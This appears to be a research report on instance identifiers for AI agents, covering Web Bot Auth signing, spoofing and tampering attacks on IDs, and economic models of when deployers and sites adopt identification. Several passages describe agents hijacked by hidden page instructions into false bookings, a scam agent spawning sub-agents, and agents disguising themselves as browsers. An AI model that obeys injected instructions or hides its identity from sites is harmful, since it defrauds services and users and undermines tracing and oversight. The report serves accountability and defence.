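# Incentives to adopt or resist instance identifiers for AI systems

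## What an instance identifier is, and who issues and checks it

An instance identifier is a unique string for one running copy of an AI system, such as a chat session or an agent working on one task for one user. Other parties can use it to recognise that copy, look up facts about it and trace what it did. Similarly, regulators and airlines use tail numbers to keep each aircraft's maintenance and incident history, and serial numbers make it possible to recall consumer products. AI systems have no equivalent in general use. Companies increasingly mark the traffic their AI systems send, but the mark shows whose system sent a request, not which copy of it.

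*The age of agents*, Lee's 2025 post for Cloudflare (a company that carries and filters traffic for websites), gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to book the best round-trip fare to New York. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user. When it opens the airline's site, it sends a web request that begins with a few labelled lines, called headers. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* prints the headers of a real request from OpenAI's browsing agent. The header that describes the visitor's software looks like an ordinary browser's. Another gives the address chatgpt.com, which is backed by a cryptographic signature valid for one hour. An airline that received this request could verify that OpenAI's agent sent it, but could not tell from the headers which OpenAI user wanted to fly or which of that user's sessions made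 the request.

With an instance identifier, the request would also carry a string unique to this session, and the same string would appear at the hotel site and the payment page. Suppose the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, follows them, and starts submitting hundreds of false bookings. The airline could refuse that one session, keep serving OpenAI's other customers, and tell OpenAI exactly which session to shut down. Today, it can cancel the account the agent used, if there was one, or block an internet address, but neither measure stops the agent at the next site.

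### The proposal and its terms

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes instance identifiers, building on brief earlier discussions of the idea. The paper defines an **instance** as an abstraction that corresponds to a user and a context window, which is the text the model is working from. One person's continuous chat with ChatGPT is an instance. An **identifier** is a unique string that refers to an instance. In the simplest format the paper considers, the string combines a code shared by every instance of the same system with a code unique to the instance. An **attribute** is any information that could pertain to the instance, and an **ID** contains both the identifier and the attributes.

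Most of an ID's usefulness comes from its attributes, which need not all be specific to one instance. Many instances share the same deployer (the organisation that runs the AI system for users) and the same system card, the document in which a developer describes a system and its test results. A record of past incidents could cover a single instance, everything one user has run, or a whole version of GPT-4. For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that this one came from or created. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure. Different readers could also have access to different parts of the ID, so a government office might see a field that a shop could not.

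The paper recommended only limited experiments, in settings where AI systems can do a lot in the world, such as moving large sums of money or contacting people. It also recommended that agents without IDs keep their access, perhaps at a slower rate.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, widened the definition of an instance to include the agent's memory and the tools it can use. It compared an instance identifier to the process number an operating system uses to tell apart two running copies of the same program. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances, so that investigators can tell which of several otherwise identical agents did what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes "traceable identity" a principle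 for agents, but says actions should be traceable to "the relevant agent or deployment", which leaves open whether they must be traceable to an individual instance.

The identifiers that engineers have built for the open web identify companies or products. The main example is Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated requests. Lee reported that when Cloudflare began to list "signed agents" in August 2025, the first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Each signature identifies the service or platform, regardless of how many people are using it.

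### What has to hold before anyone can rely on an identifier

A string is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a recipient can trust what an ID contains, and they say that even these may not be enough: the ID must arrive as its author created it, the author named on it must be the real author, the ID must belong to the instance presenting it, and the recipient must trust the author.

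Each of the first three conditions can fail through a different attack. In *tampering*, someone alters the ID on its way to the airline, for example by deleting an incident from its record. In *ID spoofing*, someone makes up an ID and passes it off as OpenAI's. In *instance spoofing*, an attacker attaches a genuine ID issued by OpenAI to their own agent.

Existing tools offer some protection against all three. The encryption used for ordinary web traffic prevents tampering in transit. A digital signature prevents ID spoofing, because only the holder of the author's secret key can produce it. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent. The paper suggests binding the ID cryptographically to each output of the instance, as C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, binds a statement of origin to a photograph. *AI Identity* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can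 enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once. This problem is most serious where users hold the weights themselves, since a deployer that keeps its weights private controls how many copies run and what each one signs.

Cryptography cannot guarantee the fourth condition, and even an honest author can be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the GPT-4 system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have passed every technical check and still misinformed the reader. If people rely on insecure identifiers, an innocent user may be blamed for what someone else's agent did, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

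### Four levels of identification

AI systems can be identified at several levels, and instance identifiers are at one end of that range. Most disagreements about "agent identity" become clearer once people specify which level they mean.

Web requests usually include a User-Agent line, in which the visiting software describes itself. A site can use this line to sort its logs and apply its rules for a named crawler, but can't use it to verify who sent the request, because any software can give another's name. Even honest agents have a reason to be vague. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running inside a Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Many operators therefore publish lists of the internet addresses they use. But an agent on rented cloud machines uses the cloud company's addresses,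 and little connects those to the business renting the machines.

**A signed deployer identifier** lets a site confirm that an agent comes from, say, OpenAI and not from an impostor exploiting OpenAI's reputation. The site can then let the agent in, limit its rate of requests or turn it away, and it knows whom to contact when something breaks. Affected services often can't tell who deployed an agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack while OpenAI was separately investigating odd behaviour in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agents they were until the two investigations connected. Signing would not have guaranteed a quicker answer, because an attacking agent can leave its requests unsigned. A deployer identifier can also have attributes attached to it. The IETF's *Registry and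 Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card on which an operator states who it is, what its bot is for and how many requests to expect.

This level is weak when one deployer serves many people. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* separates "direct" bots, which a single operator controls, from "intermediary" services, which a wide range of end users can direct. The operator's name is nearly all the relevant information about a search engine's crawler, but for a ticket-buying agent it doesn't distinguish a family booking a holiday from a tout buying up the front rows.

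A **user pseudonym** is a code that stays the same for one user of an agent service without naming the person. A ticket seller could use it to limit each customer to four seats, or to ban a tout without blocking other customers. Cloudflare's documentation mentions an experiment with forwarding information about the end user with a request. The company also scrambles usernames, separately for each domain, to make Hashed User IDs, which do a similar job for accounts at a website.

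An **instance identifier** lets a site distinguish between several agents that one user is running at once. If one goes wrong, the site can stop it without interrupting the others, and can file a complaint that the deployer can match to a single log. If the ID includes a link to the parent agent, the site can also see when a hundred seemingly unrelated agents are all sub-agents of the same parent.

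The finest level does not make the coarser ones unnecessary. A buyer who has reached the four-seat limit can open a new session and come back with a new string, so the ticket seller still needs the pseudonym. Identifying the software more exactly does not help either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its files, as a "partial identifier" because it groups together the agents that run one release and cannot tell them apart.

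### How Web Bot Auth signs and checks a request

Web Bot Auth is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice founding the project's working group, describes the group's purpose as letting bots prove that they belong to a company or developer, or form part of a product. The project therefore targets the signed deployer identifier. The current draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, dates from September 2026.

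1. The deployer generates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory, normally at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software assembles what the signature will cover. At a minimum this includes the domain of the site it is visiting and the address of the key directory. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time (the draft recommends no more than 24 hours), a fingerprint of the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
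3. The software signs all this with the private key and sends the request with three extra headers: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the directory.
4. The airline's site, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, reads that address and fetches the public key, unless it has a saved copy.
5. It checks the signature against the key and the expiry time against the clock. The result is *verified*, *invalid*, or *unverified* if it could not obtain the key. What to do next is up to the site.

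As Meunier and Major acknowledge, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the parts of the message that the signature covers. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the purchase. The draft does not authenticate users or define delegation. The protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and nothing stops an operator from dropping an address with a bad history and setting up another. The large majority of requests carry no signature, and according to the draft, a site learns nothing from its absence.

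Judged by the four conditions, Web Bot Auth protects well against a forged deployer name but less well against reuse. If the signature covers only the site's domain, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that operators sign more of the request and keep expiry times short. An operator can revoke a stolen key only by removing it from the directory and waiting for every site to refresh its copy.

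Adding an instance identifier looks technically simple. Under the draft, an agent can add further headers and sign them, so a deployer could put a session code in a signed header. But the draft defines no such header, and under its privacy section, operators should avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers where they can and take care not to sign information that would let sites link activity across contexts. This guidance works against an instance identifier, which Chan and colleagues wanted in large part for linking activity across sites.

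### Where one instance ends and the next begins

A deployer can easily issue a new identifier when a user presses "new chat". In less clear cases, the boundaries between instances are a matter of convention, and the conventions Chan and colleagues propose are partly tentative.

Under one proposal, a session that a user closes and reloads next week keeps its old identifier, because its history still shapes what it does. If the user asks the model to regenerate an answer and then carries on from both versions, the conversation splits into two branches that no longer affect each other, and each gets its own identifier with a link back to the common ancestor. If software combines two instances into a third, such as by making one user's assistant debate another's and reporting the result to both, the composite gets a new identifier and links to its parts, which may go on running separately.

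Instance IDs matter more when agents create sub-agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly through several different deployers, to make the calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, police can start from one call record and work back to the agent and user responsible. The paper acknowledges that police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly. The links also depend on deployers noticing that a new instance has formed, which they often can't do. For example, a user can paste an old conversation into a new chat by hand, or run a program at home that merges the answers of two hosted instances. To detect the pasted conversation, a deployer would have to compare the contents of a user's sessions, which the paper would reserve for high-stakes settings.

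Memory causes a deeper problem because it can undermine the reason for giving each instance its own record, which was that what happens in one session does not, by default, affect another. The simple definition from 2024 explicitly excludes memory. Where an assistant remembers a user across sessions, a malicious instruction picked up on Monday can influence a purchase on Thursday, so a clean record for Thursday's session is less reassuring than it appears. *AI Identity* also describes the opposite case, in which an agent by default remembers nothing between interactions and a lasting identity therefore has nothing to attach to.

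Lawyers and standards engineers have both had difficulty distinguishing an AI system from its individual instances. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical investigation that follows a chain of agents to one calling itself a version of Claude. Because all the Claudes start out as identical copies, it is unclear whether they are a single agent. The paper's "thin" identity avoids this question by tying each action to a human principal who is in a position to control the AI. Engineers at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed how loosely existing login standards distinguish a piece of software from a particular instance of it, according to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). Flanagan, a digital-identity consultant, doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to know which sub-agent is calling and on whose behalf. A service may only need proof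 that the agent has authority for that one action.

Starting a new instance usually takes one click. A bad record attached to an instance won't deter anyone who can discard it that easily, unless the identifier also links to earlier instances or to the user.

### The parties involved

The deployer is the natural issuer of an instance identifier, since it starts the session and keeps the logs. People who run agents on their own machines have no deployer to issue one for them. Whoever receives the request checks the identifier. Several other parties take part in the ticket purchase or help set the rules around it.

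| Actor | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Deployer | Runs the agent for the user and can issue and sign identifiers |
| User | Tells the agent what to buy and on what terms |
| Service provider | Runs the airline's site and decides which visitors to serve |
| Network provider | Carries and filters the site's traffic, and may check signatures for it |
| Payment network | Sets the rules under which the user's card pays the airline |
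| Insurer | Takes on some of the losses if the purchase goes wrong |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the computers on which the agent runs |
| Government | Makes and enforces the law, and buys AI services itself |

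## When it pays to present or require an identifier

Presenting an identifier is a small burden on an agent's deployer each time, and the deployer benefits only if the service provider treats the agent better for it. A service provider that requires identifiers must turn away visitors who lack them, including some good customers. A small model with illustrative numbers shows when each side gains. The model works for any level of identifier, from a company's signature to a code for one session, but researchers have so far measured access rates only for companies' names.

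### The deployer's condition

Let a0 be the chance that a site serves an agent without an identifier, and a1 the chance that it serves the same agent with one. V is the value of a served task to the deployer, and c is the cost of issuing the identifier. E is the added expected cost of being traceable, which includes answering complaints, paying for harm that nobody could otherwise have traced to the deployer, and losing users who dislike being tracked. Presenting the identifier pays if

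(a1 − a0) · V > c + E

Suppose a0 = 0.70, a1 = 0.90, V = $0.50, c = $0.01 and E = $0.04. The identifier adds 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.10 in expected value and costs $0.05, so the deployer gains $0.05 per task. With the same access and costs, the identifier loses money on tasks worth less than $0.25. Deployers would therefore adopt identifiers for agents that do higher-value tasks, such as booking flights, before agents that do lower-value ones, such as checking the weather.

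A site can also use the identifier to recognize and refuse the agent, as Amazon has done with some outside shopping agents. If a1 drops to 0.40, the change in access is worth −0.30 × $0.50 = −$0.15. The deployer still pays its five cents, so it loses $0.20 a task. Even if subsidies reduced c and E to zero, the deployer would prefer to stay anonymous. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says that some companies that run big crawlers or platforms accept being traceable in exchange for reliable access, while other operators avoid identification, in some cases because they expect sites to block them.

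Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured something close to a0 and a1. They fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary browser and then, within a minute or two, sent the same request under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses. Of the sites that served the browser, 21% refused the ChatGPT-User request and another 5% returned a different page. Only 0.5% refused a request under Firefox's name and 5.7% refused an unknown bot, so the sites were reacting mainly to AI names. None of these requests carried proof of who sent it. When the researchers had Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, request a sample of pages, it received 77% of those that had refused their imitation of it.

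Here a0 is 1 by construction, because the study counted only sites that served the browser. An unproven AI name lowers the chance of access to about 0.79. Applying Anthropic's 77% to the refusals under OpenAI's name gives roughly 0.95 for a proven name. Proof therefore restores most of the lost access, but an agent that can pass as a browser gets more access by not identifying itself. Identification helps agents that sites already recognise as automated and distrust. There may be many such agents, since the main comparison ran from a university network with a browser's technical fingerprint, and an agent on rented cloud machines would probably start from a lower a0. The study also measured only page reading, not purchases.

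A deployer can't easily look up a1 in advance, either. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of refusals of AI fetchers did not appear in the site's robots.txt, the file where sites publish their rules for bots.

### The service provider's condition

For the site, let p be the abusive share of unidentified requests, m the profit on an honest request and D the loss on an abusive one, which can take forms as different as Cloudflare's examples of ad fraud and fake accounts. Serving an unidentified request earns (1 − p) · m − p · D on average, and refusing it earns nothing. Refusal therefore pays once

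p > m / (m + D)

With m = $2 and D = $50, the threshold is 2/52, or about 3.8%, so the site should refuse unidentified agents when there are fewer than 25 honest requests for each abusive one.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 agent requests, and 20 of them (2%) are abusive, which is below the threshold. Each honest request earns $2 and each abusive one costs $50, so the site makes 980 × $2 − 20 × $50 = $960 by serving them all. Then half of the 980 honest requests start to carry identifiers, while the abusive ones do not. The unidentified group now has 490 honest requests and 20 abusive ones, so its abusive share is 20/510, or about 3.9%. Serving this group earns $980 and costs $1,000. The site would now save $20 by refusing unidentified requests, even though nobody is behaving worse than before.

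Refusal then changes the deployers' side. At this site a0 falls to zero, so an honest deployer that had held out gains 0.90 × $0.50 = $0.45 from identifying itself, against the same $0.05 cost. As holdouts switch, the unidentified group gets worse and the site has less reason to readmit it. How many agents have to identify themselves before this begins depends heavily on how common abuse is:

| Abusive requests per 1,000 | Honest requests that must identify before refusal breaks even | Share of honest requests |
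| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 870 | 87% |
| 10 | 740 | 75% |
| 20 | 480 | 49% |
| 30 | 220 | 23% |

At 40 per 1,000, the site would refuse unidentified agents from the start. Requirements will probably appear first where abuse is frequent or each case is expensive, and may never appear on a site where a bad visitor costs a fraction of a cent.

The same arithmetic shows when a site would want instance identifiers in addition to a company's signature. Suppose one deployer sends 1,000 signed requests and 50 come from a single hijacked session. The deployer's traffic is then 5% abusive, which is over the threshold, so a site that sees only the company's name does best to refuse all of it. With instance identifiers, the site can block the hijacked session once it detects the abuse and keep the 950 legitimate requests, worth $1,900 to the site and $475 to the deployer. A deployer with clean traffic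 gains much less, because the site was already serving its agents.

This assumes that the site can tell agents from people. If it can't, the unidentified group also includes its human customers. With 9,000 human visits added to the example, the group would always contain at least 9,000 honest requests, and refusal is worthwhile only when there are fewer than 500. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on recognising browsing agents, notes that many of them send the generic User-Agent string of an ordinary browser and that some do not identify themselves at all. It argues that this makes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective. Chan and colleagues suggest giving visitors CAPTCHA-like tests; anyone who fails would have to show an ID or accept a restricted service. They offer this as an interim measure, because software keeps getting better at passing such tests.

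The model also assumes that abusive senders stay unidentified. They face the same inequality as honest senders, but often with a larger V. If a fraudulent booking is worth $10 to the person behind it, identification that raises access from 0.70 to 0.90 is worth $2. Only an expected tracing cost of about $2 would deter that person from using an identifier, whereas the honest deployer's E was four cents. An identifier separates abusive senders from honest ones only if being traceable costs the abusers far more.

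*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies when that condition fails. In its model, an agent builds a reputation that brings in business, and repeatedly chooses between honest work and a one-off fraud. After a fraud, it restarts from a worse position. Reputation deters fraud only if the future business the agent would lose, plus the cost of starting again and any penalty, exceeds what it can take now. A good reputation also makes fraud more tempting, because clients entrust more to the agent. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct makes fraud less attractive, but also makes honest work more expensive. The paper's main application is to agents that trade on blockchains, where whoever controls an agent can cheaply abandon one identity and create another. An agent whose identifier lasts for one session is the extreme case, since it has almost no future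 business to lose.

### Silence as bad news

In the early 1980s, economists worked out a stronger version of this tipping process for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

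*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can reveal or conceal each of several facts about a product. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything relevant. Economists call this unraveling because the best sellers disclose first, which lowers the average quality of the rest and gives the next best a reason to follow.

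Applied to agents, the theory predicts that the most careful deployers identify themselves first and the others follow, until only the worst are still anonymous. The process is less smooth than in Grossman's market, where each extra apple raises the price, because a site either serves an agent or refuses it. A site well below its threshold for refusing serves unidentified agents whatever it suspects about them, so they have no reason to identify themselves.

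Full disclosure has not happened yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only seven published stable User-Agent strings and address ranges that sites could use to verify them. For 21, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. By April 2026, Cloudflare also named Google, AWS and itself among the companies that sign requests from their platforms, but a company's signature does not identify the individual instance.

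### Where disclosure breaks down

Both theorems require disclosure to be free. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews later work showing that when disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. In the deployer's condition, the corresponding cut-off was a task value of $0.25. A site therefore can't infer much from an agent's anonymity, because the agent may be malicious or may be doing a task too small to justify the five cents.

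Milgrom's result also depends on the buyer noticing that the salesman is withholding information. A shopper can see that a box has no label, but a site that receives what looks like a visit from Chrome often does not know that the visitor is an agent, so it does not notice that an identifier is missing.

Sites may also ignore the identifiers they receive. A site has to install software before it can check a signature, and has little reason to do so while few agents sign. Deployers, in turn, have little reason to sign while few sites check. Milgrom describes a similar equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores reports and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer given precise, relevant information would use it, but it looks natural on the web because sites need that software before they can use the information.

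Even attentive people can draw the wrong conclusion when information is withheld. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. A large shop that sees its fraud losses every week might learn how suspicious to be, but a small site that has one bad incident a year probably won't.

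A richer ID also gives the deployer more choice over which attributes to show. In a variant of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a site reads only three attributes and the deployer picks them, the site should expect to see safety certificates more often than incident records.

In the hardest case, a1 falls below a0 because the reader uses the identifier against the sender. Grossman's buyer can only use the number of apples to offer a fair price, but a site can use an agent's name to refuse it, and an instance identifier would give the site more options. Chan and colleagues warn that outside parties could record which IDs took part in which interactions, as cookies track people across websites, and that advertisers could then try to steer particular instances. Even without such misuse, honest senders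 may have reason to keep quiet. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when buyers differ in what they want, firms with both good and bad products may withhold quality information that would cost nothing to reveal.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring agents to identify themselves and platforms to stop blocking them covertly. By default, an agent would disclose that someone had authorised it, without naming that person. Open blocking would not raise a1, but deployers and users would at least know its value.

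### Starting from almost no users

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, treat this stand-off as a general problem with security technology. In their model, the cost of adopting is fixed, and each user's benefit grows or stays the same as others adopt. Users adopt one at a time, so the first must gain from adopting alone, the second from adopting with one other user, and so on. If early adopters would lose, nobody starts, even when a group would be better off adopting together.

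Authentication has an added difficulty, which they illustrate with email. When Bob receives an unsigned message that claims to come from Alice, he can't tell whether it is forged or Alice just hasn't started signing her messages. If he accepts unsigned messages, signing protects nobody, but if he rejects them, he cuts himself off from everyone who doesn't sign. The site with 2% abusive traffic faces the same problem.

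Their remedy is a secure way for Alice to announce that she signs everything. Bob can then reject unsigned messages in her name and still accept unsigned mail from strangers. Deployers could do the same. If OpenAI committed to signing every request from its agents, a site could reject unsigned visitors calling themselves ChatGPT without turning away any real ChatGPT agents. That would protect OpenAI's name from impostors, but it wouldn't affect agents that claim no name.

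The histories in the paper suggest two ways adoption of instance identifiers could start. SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer securely, spread because it was easy to adopt and because an organisation that switched its own machines got nearly the full benefit at once. Instance identifiers could start the same way, inside companies that want to know which of their own agents changed a file or sent a payment, since that use doesn't depend on any outside site. Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, which secures web connections, but this was not enough to spread it to the rest of the web. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates HTTPS needs, against 40 million registered .com names. HTTPS later became the norm, which Chan and colleagues attribute to awareness of its benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations.

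Each way to start adoption changes a different term in the deployer's condition. A subsidy lowers c, while a fine adds a cost to staying anonymous. Bundling the identifier with something deployers already want gives them a benefit that doesn't depend on a1. None of these methods has to reach every deployer. In the example with 20 abusive requests, identifiers on just over 480 of the 980 honest requests would lead the site to refuse all requests without one.

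### Costs to the deployer, benefits to others

Suppose every honest request in that example carries an identifier and the site refuses the 20 that don't. The site now earns $1,960 instead of $960, and deployers pay a total of 980 × $0.05 = $49. If the site gives their agents no better access than before, deployers get nothing for that money and would rather not pay it. The site then doesn't earn the extra $1,000. Economists call a benefit that goes to someone other than whoever pays for it a positive externality.

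Identifiers also benefit people other than the site's operator. When one site reports a misbehaving session and the deployer shuts it down, the shutdown protects services the agent had not yet reached, even though they did nothing, and people it would have defrauded. Identifiers also help investigators who would otherwise have spent weeks finding the deployer. But by issuing them, the deployer makes it easier for all of these parties to complain to it or sue it. Any part of E that is compensation paid to victims is a cost to the deployer but not to society as a whole. Of the $49, only the $9.80 spent on issuing identifiers is certain to be a cost to society.

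This is the main economic argument for outside pressure, and it has limits. Dranove and Jin cite a result by Jovanovic that when sellers stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose costs more than it is worth. An agent that reads public pages and harms nobody may be in that position. Requirements can also harm bystanders. When the site in the example begins to refuse unidentified agents, it gains $20, while the senders of 490 honest requests lose tasks worth $0.50 each, or $245 in total. Most could regain access by adopting identifiers, but a person who runs an agent at home may have nobody to issue one, and the site's owner has no reason to consider that person's loss.

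In principle, those who gain could pay those who lose. Ozment and Schechter find such payments difficult to arrange because the gains are usually spread thinly over many users. A mandate avoids the bargaining, but its sponsor must either cover the cost of compliance or face resistance from everyone whose costs exceed their benefits.

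## Websites and network providers that trade access for identification

Websites get most of the benefit when agents identify themselves, while deployers bear most of the burden. Websites control the access deployers want, so they can offer it in exchange for identification. Companies that filter traffic for many sites, such as Cloudflare, can arrange that exchange for all those sites at once.

### What a site gains

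Sites plan their capacity, and often their income, around the limits of human visitors, which agents don't share. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports Cloudflare's point that agents never get tired, can work day and night on many tasks at once, and tolerate obstacles that would make a person give up. A site can protect its servers by capping how fast each visitor may request pages. But if it can identify only the deployer, all of that deployer's users share one cap, and a single user whose agent checks fares every second can use it up. With a user pseudonym or an instance identifier, the site can slow down only that user or session.

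Identifiers also make abuse easier to trace. Attackers can easily change internet addresses, as Lee notes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, so blocking an address often achieves little. If requests carry only a company's signature, the site can report a time and a list of pages, and the deployer has to search thousands of sessions for a match. With an instance identifier, the deployer can go directly to the right log, which can show whether the user asked for the abuse.

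Agents also create a problem for sites that sell advertising, because advertisers may pay for ads that nobody sees. A site can leave these views out of its bills if it can reliably tell that a visitor is an agent, so a deployer identifier is enough. But the site then knows that the visit will earn it nothing, which gives it a reason to refuse the agent.

Settling a disputed order can take more detail than a login record or a deployer's signature provides. Suppose a customer receives hiking boots that she says she never ordered. The shop's records show a login with the right password, and a deployer's signature would also show that an agent placed the order. An instance identifier would lead to the session's log, which might show that she asked for the boots, that the agent bought them when she had only asked for a price, or that somebody else was using her account.

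### When all of a deployer's users share the blame

Finer identifiers can also benefit the deployer. Suppose 10,000 people use the same agent service to visit a shop, and ten of them are abusive. The 9,990 honest users each send one request a day, while the abusive users each send 50, since an agent can keep trying without stopping. As in the earlier model, the shop earns $2 on an honest request and loses $50 on an abusive one, and each served task is worth $0.50 to the deployer.

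| Shop's policy | Honest requests served | Abusive requests served | Shop's daily result | Deployer's daily value from honest users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve everyone | 9,990 | 500 | −$5,020 | $4,995 |
| Serve half of the deployer's requests | 4,995 | 250 | −$2,510 | $2,498 |
| Refuse the deployer | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse the ten abusive users | 9,990 | 0 | $19,980 | $4,995 |

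The ten are 0.1% of users, but they send almost 5% of the requests. If the shop sees only the deployer's name, its best choice is to refuse the whole service. Slowing the service down doesn't help much, because it cuts good and bad requests in the same proportion. If the shop can tell users apart, it can refuse only the ten. At the earlier cost of five cents a task, identifying the honest users would cost the deployer about $500 a day and save it from losing $4,995.

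The deployer's gain depends on how active the abusers are. If each abuser sent one request a day, like everyone else, they would cost the shop $500, against $19,980 in profit from the other users, and the shop would keep accepting requests from the whole service. The shop would still want to know who the abusers were, but the deployer would gain no extra access by identifying them. Refusing the service becomes the better choice for the shop when each abuser sends about 40 requests a day.

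A user pseudonym suits this example best, because an abuser whose session the shop blocks can open another. If the ten were honest customers whose agents had read a page with hidden instructions, an instance identifier would be better, because the shop could stop those ten sessions and let the customers start new ones. In both cases, the shop has to detect the abuse first. The identifier only determines how many other people the shop has to block.

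### What sites can offer in return

Network providers already treat identified bots better in some of their standard settings. The common bot rules in Amazon Web Services' firewall label many kinds of bot but block only unverified ones, according to AWS's *Rate limit the requests for labels that have a specified label namespace*. A site can also give each verified bot its own rate limit, so that one bot's traffic doesn't count against another's. This rule identifies bots by name, so a deployer would get no extra access under it by adding an instance identifier.

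Sites can also exempt identified agents from CAPTCHAs and other tests that check whether a visitor is human. These tests stop honest agents as well as abusive ones. *Agent Identity as a Web Primitive*, a note from the investor research firm Sacra, gives the example of Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents. Its customers' agents can prove who they are, so a site can show them fewer CAPTCHAs or write special rules for them instead of blocking all automation. Anonymous tokens might let visitors skip the same tests without identifying anyone.

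A site may go further and build an interface for agents. An agent that books a restaurant table through ordinary web pages has to work through the menu, the calendar and the booking form. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare imagines an agent finding and booking a table in one exchange instead of nine, and treats identity as the starting point. The restaurant's server would handle fewer requests, and the agent would have fewer chances to make mistakes. The restaurant could require an identifier at this interface without inconveniencing people, who would keep using the ordinary pages.

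The harshest option is to refuse agents that don't identify themselves. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking the operator's signature on every consequential request: "No signature, no entry." But Loosemore warns that some agents will work inside the customer's own browser or app, where the service may be unable to tell them from the customer. A refusal rule doesn't catch these agents, and it gives other deployers a reason to make their agents look human too.

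### How much traffic is automated

Fortune (2026), citing Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, reported in August that bots account for about 57% of web traffic. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

These figures cover all automated traffic, including search crawlers, price scrapers and password-guessing software as well as agents that work for a person. They also measure traffic rather than visitors, so an agent that opens 40 pages to compare fares adds more to the total than a person who opens two. An agent that passes for a person would presumably count as human.

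Neither figure shows what share of traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare predicted in November that agent traffic "may eclipse traditional human browsing" in the near future, but Rijo notes that the company did not say how much agent traffic there is now or when it would overtake human browsing. Agent traffic could still be a small share of the total, even if it is growing fastest.

Sites can demand identification most easily while agents bring them only a small share of their business. A site could once block a VPN or other intermediary and ask its users to switch it off, but Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents. A site that refused a leading agent service might then turn away a large share of its customers.

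### Who may join Cloudflare's programme

When Cloudflare launched its signed-agents category in August 2025, Lee set out three conditions for including an agent. End users, not a single company, had to direct the agent. Its platform had to sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent had to comply with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare promised its Enterprise customers a way to write one security rule for all signed agents.

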